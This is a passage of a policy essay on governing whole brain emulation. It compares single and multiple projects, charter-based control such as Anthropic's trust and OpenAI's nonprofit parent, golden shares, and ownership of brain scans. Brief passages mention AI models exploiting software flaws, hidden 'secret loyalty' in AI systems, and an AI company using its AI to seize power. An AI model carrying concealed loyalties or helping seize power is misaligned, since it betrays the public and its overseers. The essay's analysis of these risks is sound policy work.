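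With open access to computers, anybody could rent hosting on the same terms. Open software gives little to people who can't afford hosting. A patients' association with all the code could not scan its members, and might run a donated template for only an hour or two. Open emulation software would therefore first benefit companies and governments that already had data centres. The software could keep them from depending on one supplier, but it would do little to increase their number.

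### Hadshar and Davidson on one project or several

Forethought published an argument against a single AI project before it published MacAskill's plan for one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a future with one Western AGI project to a future with several.

Merging the projects would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still race, and regulators could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competition can also improve safety, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and want to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling chips might give the US a bigger lead and more time to pause, or it might just prompt China to do the same.

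The effect on security is unclear too. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money for each. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. Some weaknesses increase with the number of staff and buildings, so one very large project could be easier to break into than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's models would be harder to steal, but they don't know whether this would outweigh the stronger motive to steal them.

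Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging projects mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors with the expertise and motive to expose a secret loyalty in its systems. It would be under no commercial pressure to sell its best AI to everyone else, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. Its founders could write in checks and balances, but the project could abandon these policies more easily than it could escape a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

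They conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance, but stress that this is very uncertain and that good design matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if several projects turn out to be impossible to secure, or if regulators can't control racing between them. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone with a higher estimate might reasonably worry more about racing.

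The argument about power applies well to emulation. A rival project's neuroscientists would be the people most likely to notice that somebody had altered a template, and if there were only one project, it would employ all of them. The argument is somewhat weaker against MacAskill's authority, where several governments would share control, than against the American project that Hadshar and Davidson mostly have in mind. The argument about racing matters less, because emulation probably won't decide which country leads.

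The economic case for multiple AI projects applies poorly to brain emulation. Forethought argues that high costs needn't lead to a single AI project, because if revenues are more than twice the cost of development, a second project can enter, split the market and still break even. Emulation might not support even one project, because a first scan would cost billions of dollars and AI would do most of the same work for less. The field also has only a few hundred specialists, which is not many to divide among ten projects. Unless costs fall a lot, governments or philanthropists would have to fund competing projects.

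### Shulman on competition, and Hanson's reply

Competition could also be bad for the emulated people. Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that it would favour whoever copies and deletes emulations most freely. He describes an employer who regularly saves an emulation's state and finds the moment when it worked best, perhaps rested and absorbed in a problem. For each short task, the employer starts a copy from that moment and deletes it when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. An employer could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

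Copies that accepted this treatment would outbid those that didn't for computing power. Over time, most emulations would belong to what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some people might not find such sacrifice very hard to accept. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

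A country could ban the practice, but its economy would fall behind. Shulman assumes that economies based on emulation might double every few weeks, so a permissive country could soon have overwhelming military power. Other countries would then drop their own bans or come under its influence. Only some form of global governance could stop this. That would mean moving back towards a single authority, though Shulman imagines joint inspection teams of copied emulations rather than a treaty board.

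High costs would limit how many copies an employer could run, but they would make deletion more tempting. Suppose running Ruth costs $40,000 an hour. Letting her sleep for eight hours then costs the host $320,000, and running her for a whole day costs $960,000. If she does six hours of good work a day, each good hour costs $160,000. If the host instead deleted her after each hour and restarted her from the same good morning, a good hour would cost $40,000.

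The argument is less convincing about what a country would lose by refusing, because Shulman assumed that emulations would replace people in almost every job. If AI does most of that work more cheaply, a country that protects copies gives up little growth and has much less reason to abandon those protections. A smaller problem would remain, since hosting companies could still move to whichever country had the weakest protections.

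The economist Robin Hanson doubts that superorganisms would take over. In *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, he points out that evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty in small groups and much less in large ones. Copies that did different jobs would learn different things, and there might be no easy way to merge them. An employer who kept restarting everyone from one saved mind would lose much of that learning. Hanson expects copies of a single trained worker to cooperate somewhat better than strangers, but sees no reason to expect the same across a whole civilisation.

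He also thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including what resources the copy would start with and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computers.

This is a good answer to the prediction that superorganisms would take over. It is much less help to a country that wants to protect its copies, because lives also end for commercial reasons under Hanson's contracts. A country that outlawed such contracts would face competition from countries that didn't. Hanson's alternative also needs enforceable property rights, partly to stop other emulations' copies from enslaving people, so it too depends on computers that their owners can protect.

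### How the security condition looks in 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), attackers were combining software designed for testing defences with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the AI found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes, with only rudimentary instructions from the hacker.

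Theft of AI computing is closer to what Eckersley and Sandberg had in mind. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who use stolen accounts to run AI models at the victims' expense. Tredger (2026) reports in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* that one of them made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The same researchers linked this person or group to a service that sold unlimited AI access for about $60 a month.

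That theft came to roughly $120,000 an hour, three times what it would cost to run Ruth. Stealing a host would be harder than this comparison suggests, because the bill was for requests to a shared service and the thief never controlled the chips behind it. To run Ruth, a thief would have to take control of 20,000 connected chips and load a template of several petabytes without being noticed. But if engineers compressed emulations enough to run on a few dozen chips, a stolen cloud account might be enough. Criminals already use such accounts to run their own cryptocurrency software, and CrowdStrike found that crime aimed at cloud computing had risen 171% over its reporting period, according to Business Standard (2026).

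All this shows that much of today's computing is easy to steal, but not that the insecurity is deep and unavoidable. The NCSC saw attackers use no new weaknesses, and it thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the attack software is easy to detect, though later versions may not be. A company trusted with people's minds should also be better defended than the average victim, and three months of attacks are poor evidence of how secure computing will be in the 2040s.

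More worryingly, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. Models that can do this may find weaknesses that even a careful host doesn't know about. Defenders benefit too, and large technology companies now fix hundreds of weaknesses in a single update. But David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacker's software can easily tell whether an attack has worked. A defensive change can break the system it is meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each one.

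Having many projects makes theft more likely if they hold the same templates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each host has a 1% chance every year of losing its templates to a thief. The chance that somebody steals Ruth's within twenty years would be:

one host: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

ten hosts, each with her template: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If each of the ten hosts kept different people's templates instead, Ruth's risk would stay at 18% and no single theft would expose everyone. It would therefore be safer for independent projects to share methods than templates. But the calculation assumes that break-ins are unrelated, and ten hosts running the same open-source software might share a flaw.

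Open methods and software seem reasonable while hosting requires a large data centre, because a thief with a template and all the code would have nowhere to run the emulation. But nobody can withdraw published code, so it will still be available once hosting becomes cheap. Before publishing, developers would therefore have to judge how secure computers will be decades later.

### Seizing one project or all of them

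Having many projects protects the world better than it protects any particular person. A captor would have to win over or defeat every project to control emulation everywhere, but would need only the project that held Ruth's template to control her. Even the wider protection depends on the projects being independent of each other. Ten companies in one country answer to the same government, and ten that rent computers from the same cloud company could all lose access at once.

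Rivals would be good at recognising abuse but would have no right to look inside each other's data centres. Wong (2024) is more optimistic in *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*, written for Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation. He expects the early work to be open-source and closely watched. He also expects a malicious emulation's heavy use of electricity and hardware to reveal it, unless it runs in one of the few very large data centres, which he says people constantly monitor. But early copies would run in those data centres, and the people monitoring them would probably work for the owner.

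If a captor took over one project, the others could carry on, and people whose templates were elsewhere would be unaffected. This is an advantage over a monopoly, although it wouldn't help anyone whose template the captor had already copied. If the software were public, the owner of an abusive host might also start again in another country after a government shut the host down.

With several projects, there would be no central board to capture, but somebody would still have to decide what went into the shared software. A maintainer who slipped in a hidden change could affect every host that installed it, although other programmers might catch it. Each project would also have great power over its own templates. If Ruth's host refused to release her template, no other project would have the authority to make it do so, and her family would have to rely on the courts in the host's country.

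## The case for a private project bound by its charter

Ruth's family would need the courts less if her host's own charter stopped it from misusing her template. A charter is the founding document that sets out who controls a company and what it may do. Founders can write one in weeks under existing company law, while governments might spend years negotiating a treaty. The founders can also sell shares in many countries, so that people in all of them lose money if one government seizes the project.

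But keeping governments out does not restrain the company's owners. Several legal arrangements can take particular decisions out of an owner's control, and AI companies already use some of them.

### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies should build AGI with investors from everywhere. His model has five parts:

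- People, funds and governments around the world can buy shares, and many do.
- The company and its host government make it hard for any state to expropriate the company, meaning to seize it or its profits.
- Directors supervise the company more closely than the board of an ordinary large firm would.
- The host government sets rules for responsible AI development, and may go into partnership with the company.
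- Countries add treaties and other agreements where these are desirable and feasible.

His illustration is an American company whose three classes of share carry one vote, ten votes and a thousand votes each. Anyone could buy the first kind. The others might go only to citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI, with the thousand-vote shares reserved for founders and other key parties. Any one foreign country might own up to 20%. The American government would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company would also put some data centres abroad, where a seizure at home couldn't reach them.

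Bostrom thinks a private project bound by its charter would be quicker to set up than a treaty, because today's AI companies are already close to being one. Private investors would supply the money, and the companies would have less reason to fight this plan than a plan that replaced them. He also thinks such a project would be harder for a single government to take over. Influential Americans would own shares and would object if Washington confiscated those shares. Any risky step would need the agreement of both the company and its host government, whereas a government running its own project could go ahead alone.

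He argues that the model is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of humanity. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts the state project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But that compares ownership, and votes can be far more concentrated. In Bostrom's own illustration, suppose founders hold thousand-vote shares that make up 1% of the company and everybody else holds one-vote shares:

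(1 × 1,000) ÷ (1 × 1,000 + 99 × 1) ≈ 91% of the votes

So millions of people could share the profits while a handful controlled the company.

Critics doubt that the US can credibly promise to leave such a company alone. He replied that investors still lend to the American government for thirty years at interest rates that aren't high by historical standards, so they evidently trust its financial commitments and property law. That is some evidence, but trusting a government to repay a loan is different from trusting it to leave alone a company that could question copies of its opponents. Critics also point out that Chinese property rights are weaker. He answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable, which seems right.

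Another complaint is that the model would enrich founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom opposes confiscating gains made under existing rules, but would accept higher taxes on enormous ones. Another worry is that a company might use its AI to seize power. He replies that the host government could watch for this, and that officials running a state project might try the same thing. Others fear that the richest company in history could make a temporary arrangement permanent. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before superintelligence, and hopes that people will see more clearly by then what should replace it.

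Funding is a more basic problem for emulation. Investors would buy into AGI because they expect vast profits, which emulation probably can't offer. An emulation project is more likely to begin inside an AI company, under a charter that the company's founders wrote with AI in mind.

In some disputes, the model also protects the company at Ruth's expense. Her template would be one of the company's assets, and the foreign data centres, treaties and influential shareholders that kept a dictator away from it would also obstruct a democratic government trying to rescue her. Shareholders who wanted a return might well oppose the rescue. A charter meant to serve Ruth therefore has to bind the owners too.

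### Anthropic's trust

A purpose trust holds property to advance a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The AI developer Anthropic created one called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock market listing, the trust owns a single share that carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that this majority is four of the seven directors.

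The trustees share power with the founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes a separate founders' share that would carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the remaining board seats. Seven co-founders would hold it through a jointly owned company. Together they own roughly 10% of Anthropic's shares, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, so they could keep a majority of these votes with about 2% of Anthropic's shares. If most of them couldn't agree how to vote, the founders' share would be voted in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. It would expire once fewer than three of the seven had remained in the joint company for 90 days.

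Who counts as a founder matters a great deal under these rules. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the group excludes Mann, although Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder.

Hardly anyone outside the company can enforce the trust. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could go to court to enforce it, but the public has no such right. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue such a company for neglecting its mission. Delaware law would let them sue only as shareholders, though $2 million of shares is enough if the company is listed. Ruth's family and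 a few allies could perhaps afford that, but they would probably lose, because courts accept almost any balance that informed directors with no personal stake in the decision could reasonably choose.

It is less clear who can change the trust. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that, under the early October charter, nobody could convert the trust's share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. The trust's own rules were still unpublished, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter them without the trustees. The October filing would also give employees votes on a few matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that founders and employees could together overrule the trust. That power is a sensible precaution against rogue trustees, but it gives the final say to insiders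 the trust is supposed to restrain.

The trust can also lose power without any change to the rules. When loops was writing, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May. The vacancy reduced its four-to-three majority to a three-to-three tie, which the chief executive could break. The trustees could restore the majority by appointing somebody.

Better jobs can also tempt trustees. Anthropic (2026) describes its trustees as independent of management and investors, with no shares in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that this influenced his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a senior post has a reason not to annoy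 the people who could offer it. An emulation company could bar its trustees from taking jobs at the company for several years after they step down.

Even a determined trust would have trouble protecting one template. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise and replace directors. If an emulation company's managers started an illegal copy of Ruth, trustees with the same powers would have to find out, choose new directors and wait for those directors to act.

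### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

A nonprofit parent controls a business directly by choosing its directors. The nonprofit's own directors usually choose their successors, and no shareholder can vote them out. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a subsidiary that could take investors' money.

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Its legal right to do so was not in serious doubt. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them also stood to lose money if a planned sale of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, fell through. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the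 board.

The nonprofit survived, but its directors had learned that they had little power once the staff and the main investor opposed them. They may have made a bad decision, and the employees may have been right to resist. An emulation company's board would face the same problem if it dismissed a popular chief executive for secretly running copies of people and could not publish the evidence without exposing the people copied.

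The state attorney general, who supervises charities, is the main outside enforcer of a nonprofit's purpose. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 they allowed a version that gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

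The attorneys general therefore made a difference without owning a share. But they are elected politicians with small staffs and many other duties. Ruth's family could complain to one but could not normally make that official act, and an attorney general from the captor's party might choose not to.

OpenAI also shows how a parent can keep formal control while losing much of its independence. Staff, computers and revenue accumulated in the subsidiary, so the nonprofit could hardly have continued alone. After the restructuring, almost all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general obtained a promise of somewhat more separation. An emulation charity could go further by allowing no shared directors and keeping enough money to store every template if it had to close the business.

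### Golden shares and what happens to them

The holder of a golden share can veto a short list of decisions, however small a stake the share represents. Only the holder can use the veto, and other people usually can't make it do so. If the company ignores a veto, the holder can sue. The owners ordinarily can't remove the veto without the holder's consent, so anyone trying to capture the company has to persuade the holder or find a decision that isn't on the list.

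European governments kept golden shares in many companies they privatised, and from 2002 the EU's Court of Justice struck down most of those it reviewed because they discouraged investors from other member states. It upheld a Belgian veto over gas infrastructure, which the minister could use only against specific decisions, within strict time limits and on stated grounds that a court could review. The EU rules concern vetoes that states create, so they wouldn't normally prevent a private trustee from holding one. But the Belgian limits are a good model for any veto, because they make arbitrary refusals easier to challenge.

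Portugal's experience shows how quickly a veto can fail. In June 2010 about 74% of the votes at a Portugal Telecom shareholders' meeting favoured selling its stake in Vivo, a Brazilian mobile phone company, to Spain's Telefónica. The Portuguese government used its golden share to block the sale. Eight days later the Court of Justice ruled that the share was unlawful, and the company sold the stake before the end of July. The veto had delayed the sale by a month and raised the price from €7.15 billion to €7.5 billion.

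Private guardians sometimes relax the limits they are meant to enforce, too. When the news agency Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave a golden share to a company whose directors had to protect Reuters's editorial independence, partly by preventing anyone from owning more than 15% of the agency. In 2008 those directors let the Thomson family own about 53% of the company formed when Reuters merged with Thomson, because they thought a financially weak Reuters might not be able to stay independent. They may have been right, since the agency still has a reputation for independence. But an emulation company's guardians could face the same choice whenever the company ran short of money.

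The American government obtained a golden share in US Steel in June 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. While Donald Trump is president, the company needs consent from him or someone he appoints to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production abroad, close certain plants or cut promised investment. When he leaves office, the power passes to government departments. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois but reversed the decision after the administration threatened to use the share.

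This worked well for people who wanted the plant to stay open. An equivalent share in an emulation company would let a president forbid the company to move Ruth's template abroad, even if she needed to escape that president. A state veto protects against foreign buyers by giving more power to the government of the country where the computers are.

### A 90% shareholder against one trustee

Suppose Ruth's host is a company with 1,000 ordinary shares and a charter that limits it to one running copy of each person. An independent trustee holds one extra share, which pays no dividends. The company may not sell a template, raise the number of copies or move hosting abroad without the trustee's written consent. An investor then buys 900 of the ordinary shares and wants to run fifty copies of Ruth in another country.

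The investor calls a meeting and wins the vote by 900 to 100. That majority can replace every director and would ordinarily be enough to approve the plan, but the company still can't lawfully carry it out without the trustee's consent. The investor then proposes deleting the veto from the charter. This also fails, because in most countries owners can't abolish the special rights of a class of shares unless holders of that class agree, and the trustee holds the only share in the class.

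The investor might get around the failed amendment by merging the company into a new one whose charter has no veto. In 1989 a Delaware court held that a class of shareholders whose consent was needed for harmful changes to the charter had no say when a merger caused the harm. In 1998 the state's supreme court protected another class because its charter also mentioned mergers. Ruth's protection could therefore depend on whether the charter mentions them too.

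If the lawyers remembered those words, the investor could still try to replace the trustee. The investor elects the company's directors, so if they appoint the next trustee, the investor only has to wait for the current term to end or offer the trustee a better job. The charter could instead let a court, a patients' association and the families of scanned people each appoint one of three trustees, with terms that end in different years. The investor would then need to win over two of them.

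The investor could also refuse to put in more money. Running one copy costs about $350 million a year, so a company that runs three people needs over $1 billion annually. When the company is close to bankruptcy, the investor could offer to save it if the trustee approves the plan. The trustee could refuse and have every copy paused. The company could probably afford this, since the drives to store a template of a few petabytes might cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. Ruth would lose time but would not have to work for the investor. The company could pay for the storage when it first scans each person.

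Bankruptcy is more dangerous than a pause, because a court can approve a sale of the company's assets without the owners' agreement, and the investor might be the highest bidder. A charter could require the trustee's consent before the company files for bankruptcy, but an American court might not enforce that. In 2016 a Delaware bankruptcy court refused to enforce a golden share that a lender had obtained to block a filing. Two years later an appeals court elsewhere in the country upheld a similar veto belonging to a genuine investor. A trustee with no money in the company would be neither a lender nor an investor, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

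The easiest way round the veto is a licence. The company signs a contract that lets the investor's foreign firm run Ruth's template for 99 years, and the foreign firm starts fifty copies the next day. The contract avoids all three vetoes, and the trustee may not hear of it, because the company has sold nothing, still runs only one copy of her, and has not moved its own hosting.

A better charter would bar the company and its subsidiaries from letting anyone else read, copy or run a template without the trustee's consent, whatever the contract was called. But the company would then need permission to use a new cloud supplier or make a backup abroad. A trustee who approved hundreds of routine requests a year could more easily miss a harmful one. A trustee who held the scans directly would have a stronger position, but that is a separate design under different law.

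### What staff, investors and governments can do anyway

Formal rules work only if people follow them. OpenAI's employees had no legal right to reinstate Altman, but the company was worth little without them. Emulation specialists would have even more leverage, since there are so few of them, and could use it to help a captor or to stop one. The copies themselves could not resign, and if AI systems did most of the work, a mass resignation by staff would matter less, so the formal rules would become more important.

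Investors can also have influence without votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. The agreements also limit investors, capping Amazon's stake at 12%. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion, and Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion of total computing commitments, against $131 billion on hand. None of this shows that an investor has changed a safety decision. But a company with such large bills needs steady income, so its trustees would find it hard to insist on anything that cut revenue sharply.

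Anthropic's founders expect this kind of pressure. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the filing that they had never had extra votes and wanted them partly as insulation from outside shareholders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the company also plans for their departure: once their special share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a buyer trying to replace the board. These measures defend well against a hostile investor, but they would protect the founders equally well if the founders were the problem.

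Governments can put pressure on a company without owning it. In 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, and no trustee or founder had a vote on the decision. Bostrom lists other methods the US government already uses with arms manufacturers, such as placing officials in factories, deciding who gets security clearances and ordering companies to put government contracts first. An emulation company that depended on public contracts or data centre permits might agree to run a copy of a dissident long before anyone proposed to nationalise it.

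### How few people a captor would need

A captor who wanted to use the charter against Ruth would need only the trustee's cooperation in the simplest design, and perhaps that of three people in a trust with five members. This is less protection than under an international authority, where a captor would need nine governments, but more than in an ordinary company, where a buyer with enough money needs nobody else's permission. A design that required agreement from a trustee, an outside charity and scanned people holding a separate class of shares would be harder to capture, provided that the same company didn't pay all of them.

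Some forms of capture would be public. A listed company must announce a change of control, new directors and amendments to its charter, and journalists found the details of Anthropic's founders' share within hours of its filing. But a licence between two private firms could stay secret for years, so the trustee needs a right to inspect contracts and computers, and enough money to hire people who understand them.

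A court could forbid the transfer if the trustee found the licence before the file left, but afterwards it would be too late. The veto therefore has an advantage over a shareholder lawsuit, which usually begins after the damage is done, but only if the company's engineers refuse to release a template without the trustee's signature.

The trustee would also gain power over the person they are meant to protect. If Ruth's family found her a kinder host abroad, the move would need the trustee's consent, just as the investor's scheme would. A timid trustee might refuse, and a corrupt one might ask for money. The charter could exempt transfers that Ruth herself requested, but the company would need a reliable way to know what she wanted, since a captor could restart her copy until it agreed to go.

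## The case for each person owning their own scan

The law could give Ruth herself the veto over her template that a charter can give to a trustee. If every scan belonged to the person whose brain it records, no company, government or international board could run a template without that person's consent. Anyone who wanted to staff a ministry with a thousand emulated experts would have to persuade a thousand people, much as rulers have always needed willing officials. The power to refuse would lie with everyone who had a scan, so there would be no board to pack or treaty to amend.

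Copies of one agreeable person could fill all thousand posts, so ownership may fail as a defence against dictators. But the people who first argued for such rights worried mostly about how helpless an emulation would be. Sandberg points out in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) that anybody with access to a host could erase or alter an emulated person, or copy them without leaving a trace. He recommends strict privacy protection, and wants emulated people to own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Hardly anyone could afford 20,000 chips, but owning the hardware would protect Ruth better than owning the scan, because a host that rents her its chips can still switch her off.

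Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that nobody should put a digital mind of any kind to work without its informed consent if it is capable of giving it. They add that pirating such a mind can amount to kidnapping. Their rule protects the running mind, while ownership of a scan protects the person who was scanned, and the two could disagree.

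### Selling, compensating and forbidding

"Owning" a scan could mean several things. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law can protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it and pay whatever a court or official decides it was worth. Under an inalienability rule, the holder can't sell it.

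Suppose a firm wants to run fifty copies of Ruth to check engineering designs. If a property rule protects her scan, she can refuse any offer, however large. But she can also sell the scan outright, and the firm could then run five thousand copies or resell the scan to a government. A scanning company could offer free preservation to anyone who signed over their scan, and plenty of people who couldn't otherwise afford it would probably accept. Within a few years, that company might lawfully own most of the world's scans.

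A liability rule would let the firm start the fifty copies without asking Ruth and pay her afterwards. If a court valued her work at $400 an hour, roughly a senior engineer's fee, compensation would add 1% to the $40,000 an hour it costs to run each copy. That wouldn't deter anyone who could afford the computers, especially someone who wanted her secrets. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge that official valuations can be far too low for an owner with a sentimental attachment to a piece of land, and people are presumably more attached to their minds than to land.

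Liability rules are more useful when a project needs agreement from many owners. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 citizens would each pay $100 to turn a tract of land into a park. A thousand people own the tract, and each values their plot at $8,000. The park is worth $10 million to the town and the land is worth $8 million to its owners, yet the sale may fail because owners hold out for more of the $2 million difference. A generic emulation pieced together from thousands of donors would have the same problem, since any donor could block it or demand a very high price. Paying every donor a standard fee might be fair in that case, because nobody would be running an emulation of any particular donor.

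An inalienability rule would prevent the firm from buying Ruth's template at all. Calabresi and Melamed give two reasons for such rules that fit emulation well. The first is that a sale can hurt outsiders, as when a landowner sells to a polluter and there are too many neighbours to club together and pay the owner not to. Similarly, someone who sells a loyal template to a would-be dictator harms millions of people who had no part in the deal. The second is that people sometimes want to bind themselves against temptation, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Someone who is dying and short of money may agree to terms they would never accept in good health.

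The rule would need careful wording, because a ban on all use would leave Ruth in storage for ever. It could let her license a set number of copies for a set time, but not sign away her power to withdraw. The firm might then start fifty copies on Tuesday and have to pause them on Wednesday if she withdrew. Investors would pay less for a licence like that, so Ruth would find it harder to pay for her own hosting. The law could also mix the rules, as it already does with houses, which owners can sell and governments can take for compensation. It might make permission to run a template inalienable but let people sell anonymous measurements from their scans.

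### What the law gives Ruth now

Courts have been reluctant to treat parts of the body as property once they leave it. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California had to decide whether John Moore, a leukaemia patient, could sue over the use of his cells. According to his complaint, which the court assumed to be true for this purpose, surgeons at a university hospital in Los Angeles removed his spleen in 1976, and his doctor, David Golde, had arranged beforehand to keep parts of it for research without telling him. Over the next seven years, Moore repeatedly travelled from Seattle to give blood, bone marrow and other samples because he believed his health required it. Meanwhile, Golde grew a cell line from Moore's cells, the university applied for a patent on it, and companies agreed to pay Golde and the university at least $440,000. Golde also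 acquired rights to 75,000 shares.

The Supreme Court of California decided that Moore could sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests, but could not sue anyone for taking his property. The majority feared that property claims would burden researchers who used cells without knowing of any wrongdoing, and thought that legislators should decide whether to create such a right. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented, arguing that judges had long developed this kind of law and didn't need to wait for legislators.

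If courts treated scans the same way, Ruth would have a claim against a doctor who concealed a deal with an emulation company, but perhaps none against the company. Only Golde, as Moore's physician, had a duty to disclose. The university, the researcher and the two drug companies could be liable only through their connection with him, and a firm that bought Ruth's scan third-hand would have an even weaker connection to her doctor. The ruling could help if Ruth consented before she died, but it would be much harder to apply if her relatives arranged the preservation afterwards.

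Another American case bears on whether she could change hosts. Around 6,000 patients who had given tissue to Washington University asked it to send their samples to a surgeon who was moving elsewhere. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that the university owned the samples. The patients could stop taking part in the research, but they couldn't choose who kept their tissue.

Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to require special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording the brain's electrical signals. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset and found that Emotiv stored his recordings on its own servers and used customers' data for research. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its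 terms and that the research data was anonymous. The court held that research still required specific consent and ordered the company to delete his data.

A court that took this view would probably not let a hosting firm rely on a sentence buried in Ruth's preservation contract. But the amendment protects brain activity, and a scan of preserved tissue records structure, so a judge would have to stretch the wording to cover the scan. Deletion would also be a terrible remedy for Ruth, because the scan might be all that was left of her brain. Girardi still had his brain when Emotiv erased the recordings.

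American state laws have the same gap between activity and structure. Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. Their definitions centre on measurements of nervous system activity. Photographing slices of a dead brain under a microscope measures no activity, so a company could argue that even a complete brain scan isn't neural data. These laws also give rights to consumers, a term courts would most likely read as covering only living people.

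The recommendation on neurotechnology that UNESCO's 194 member states adopted in November 2025 is better worded. According to a guide from UNESCO's Canadian, German and British commissions, neural data includes information about the nervous system's structure as well as its activity. Governments should require either an explicit opt-in or "a legal basis" before anyone collects, processes or shares such data. The second option is a large loophole if the government is the captor, because it can create a legal basis by passing a law. The recommendation isn't binding, but lawyers at Covington, in Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, think it may still influence legislation, since UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. The neurotechnology recommendation's main protection is the right to decide at any time whether to use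 neurotechnology or be subject to it, which a dead person can't exercise.

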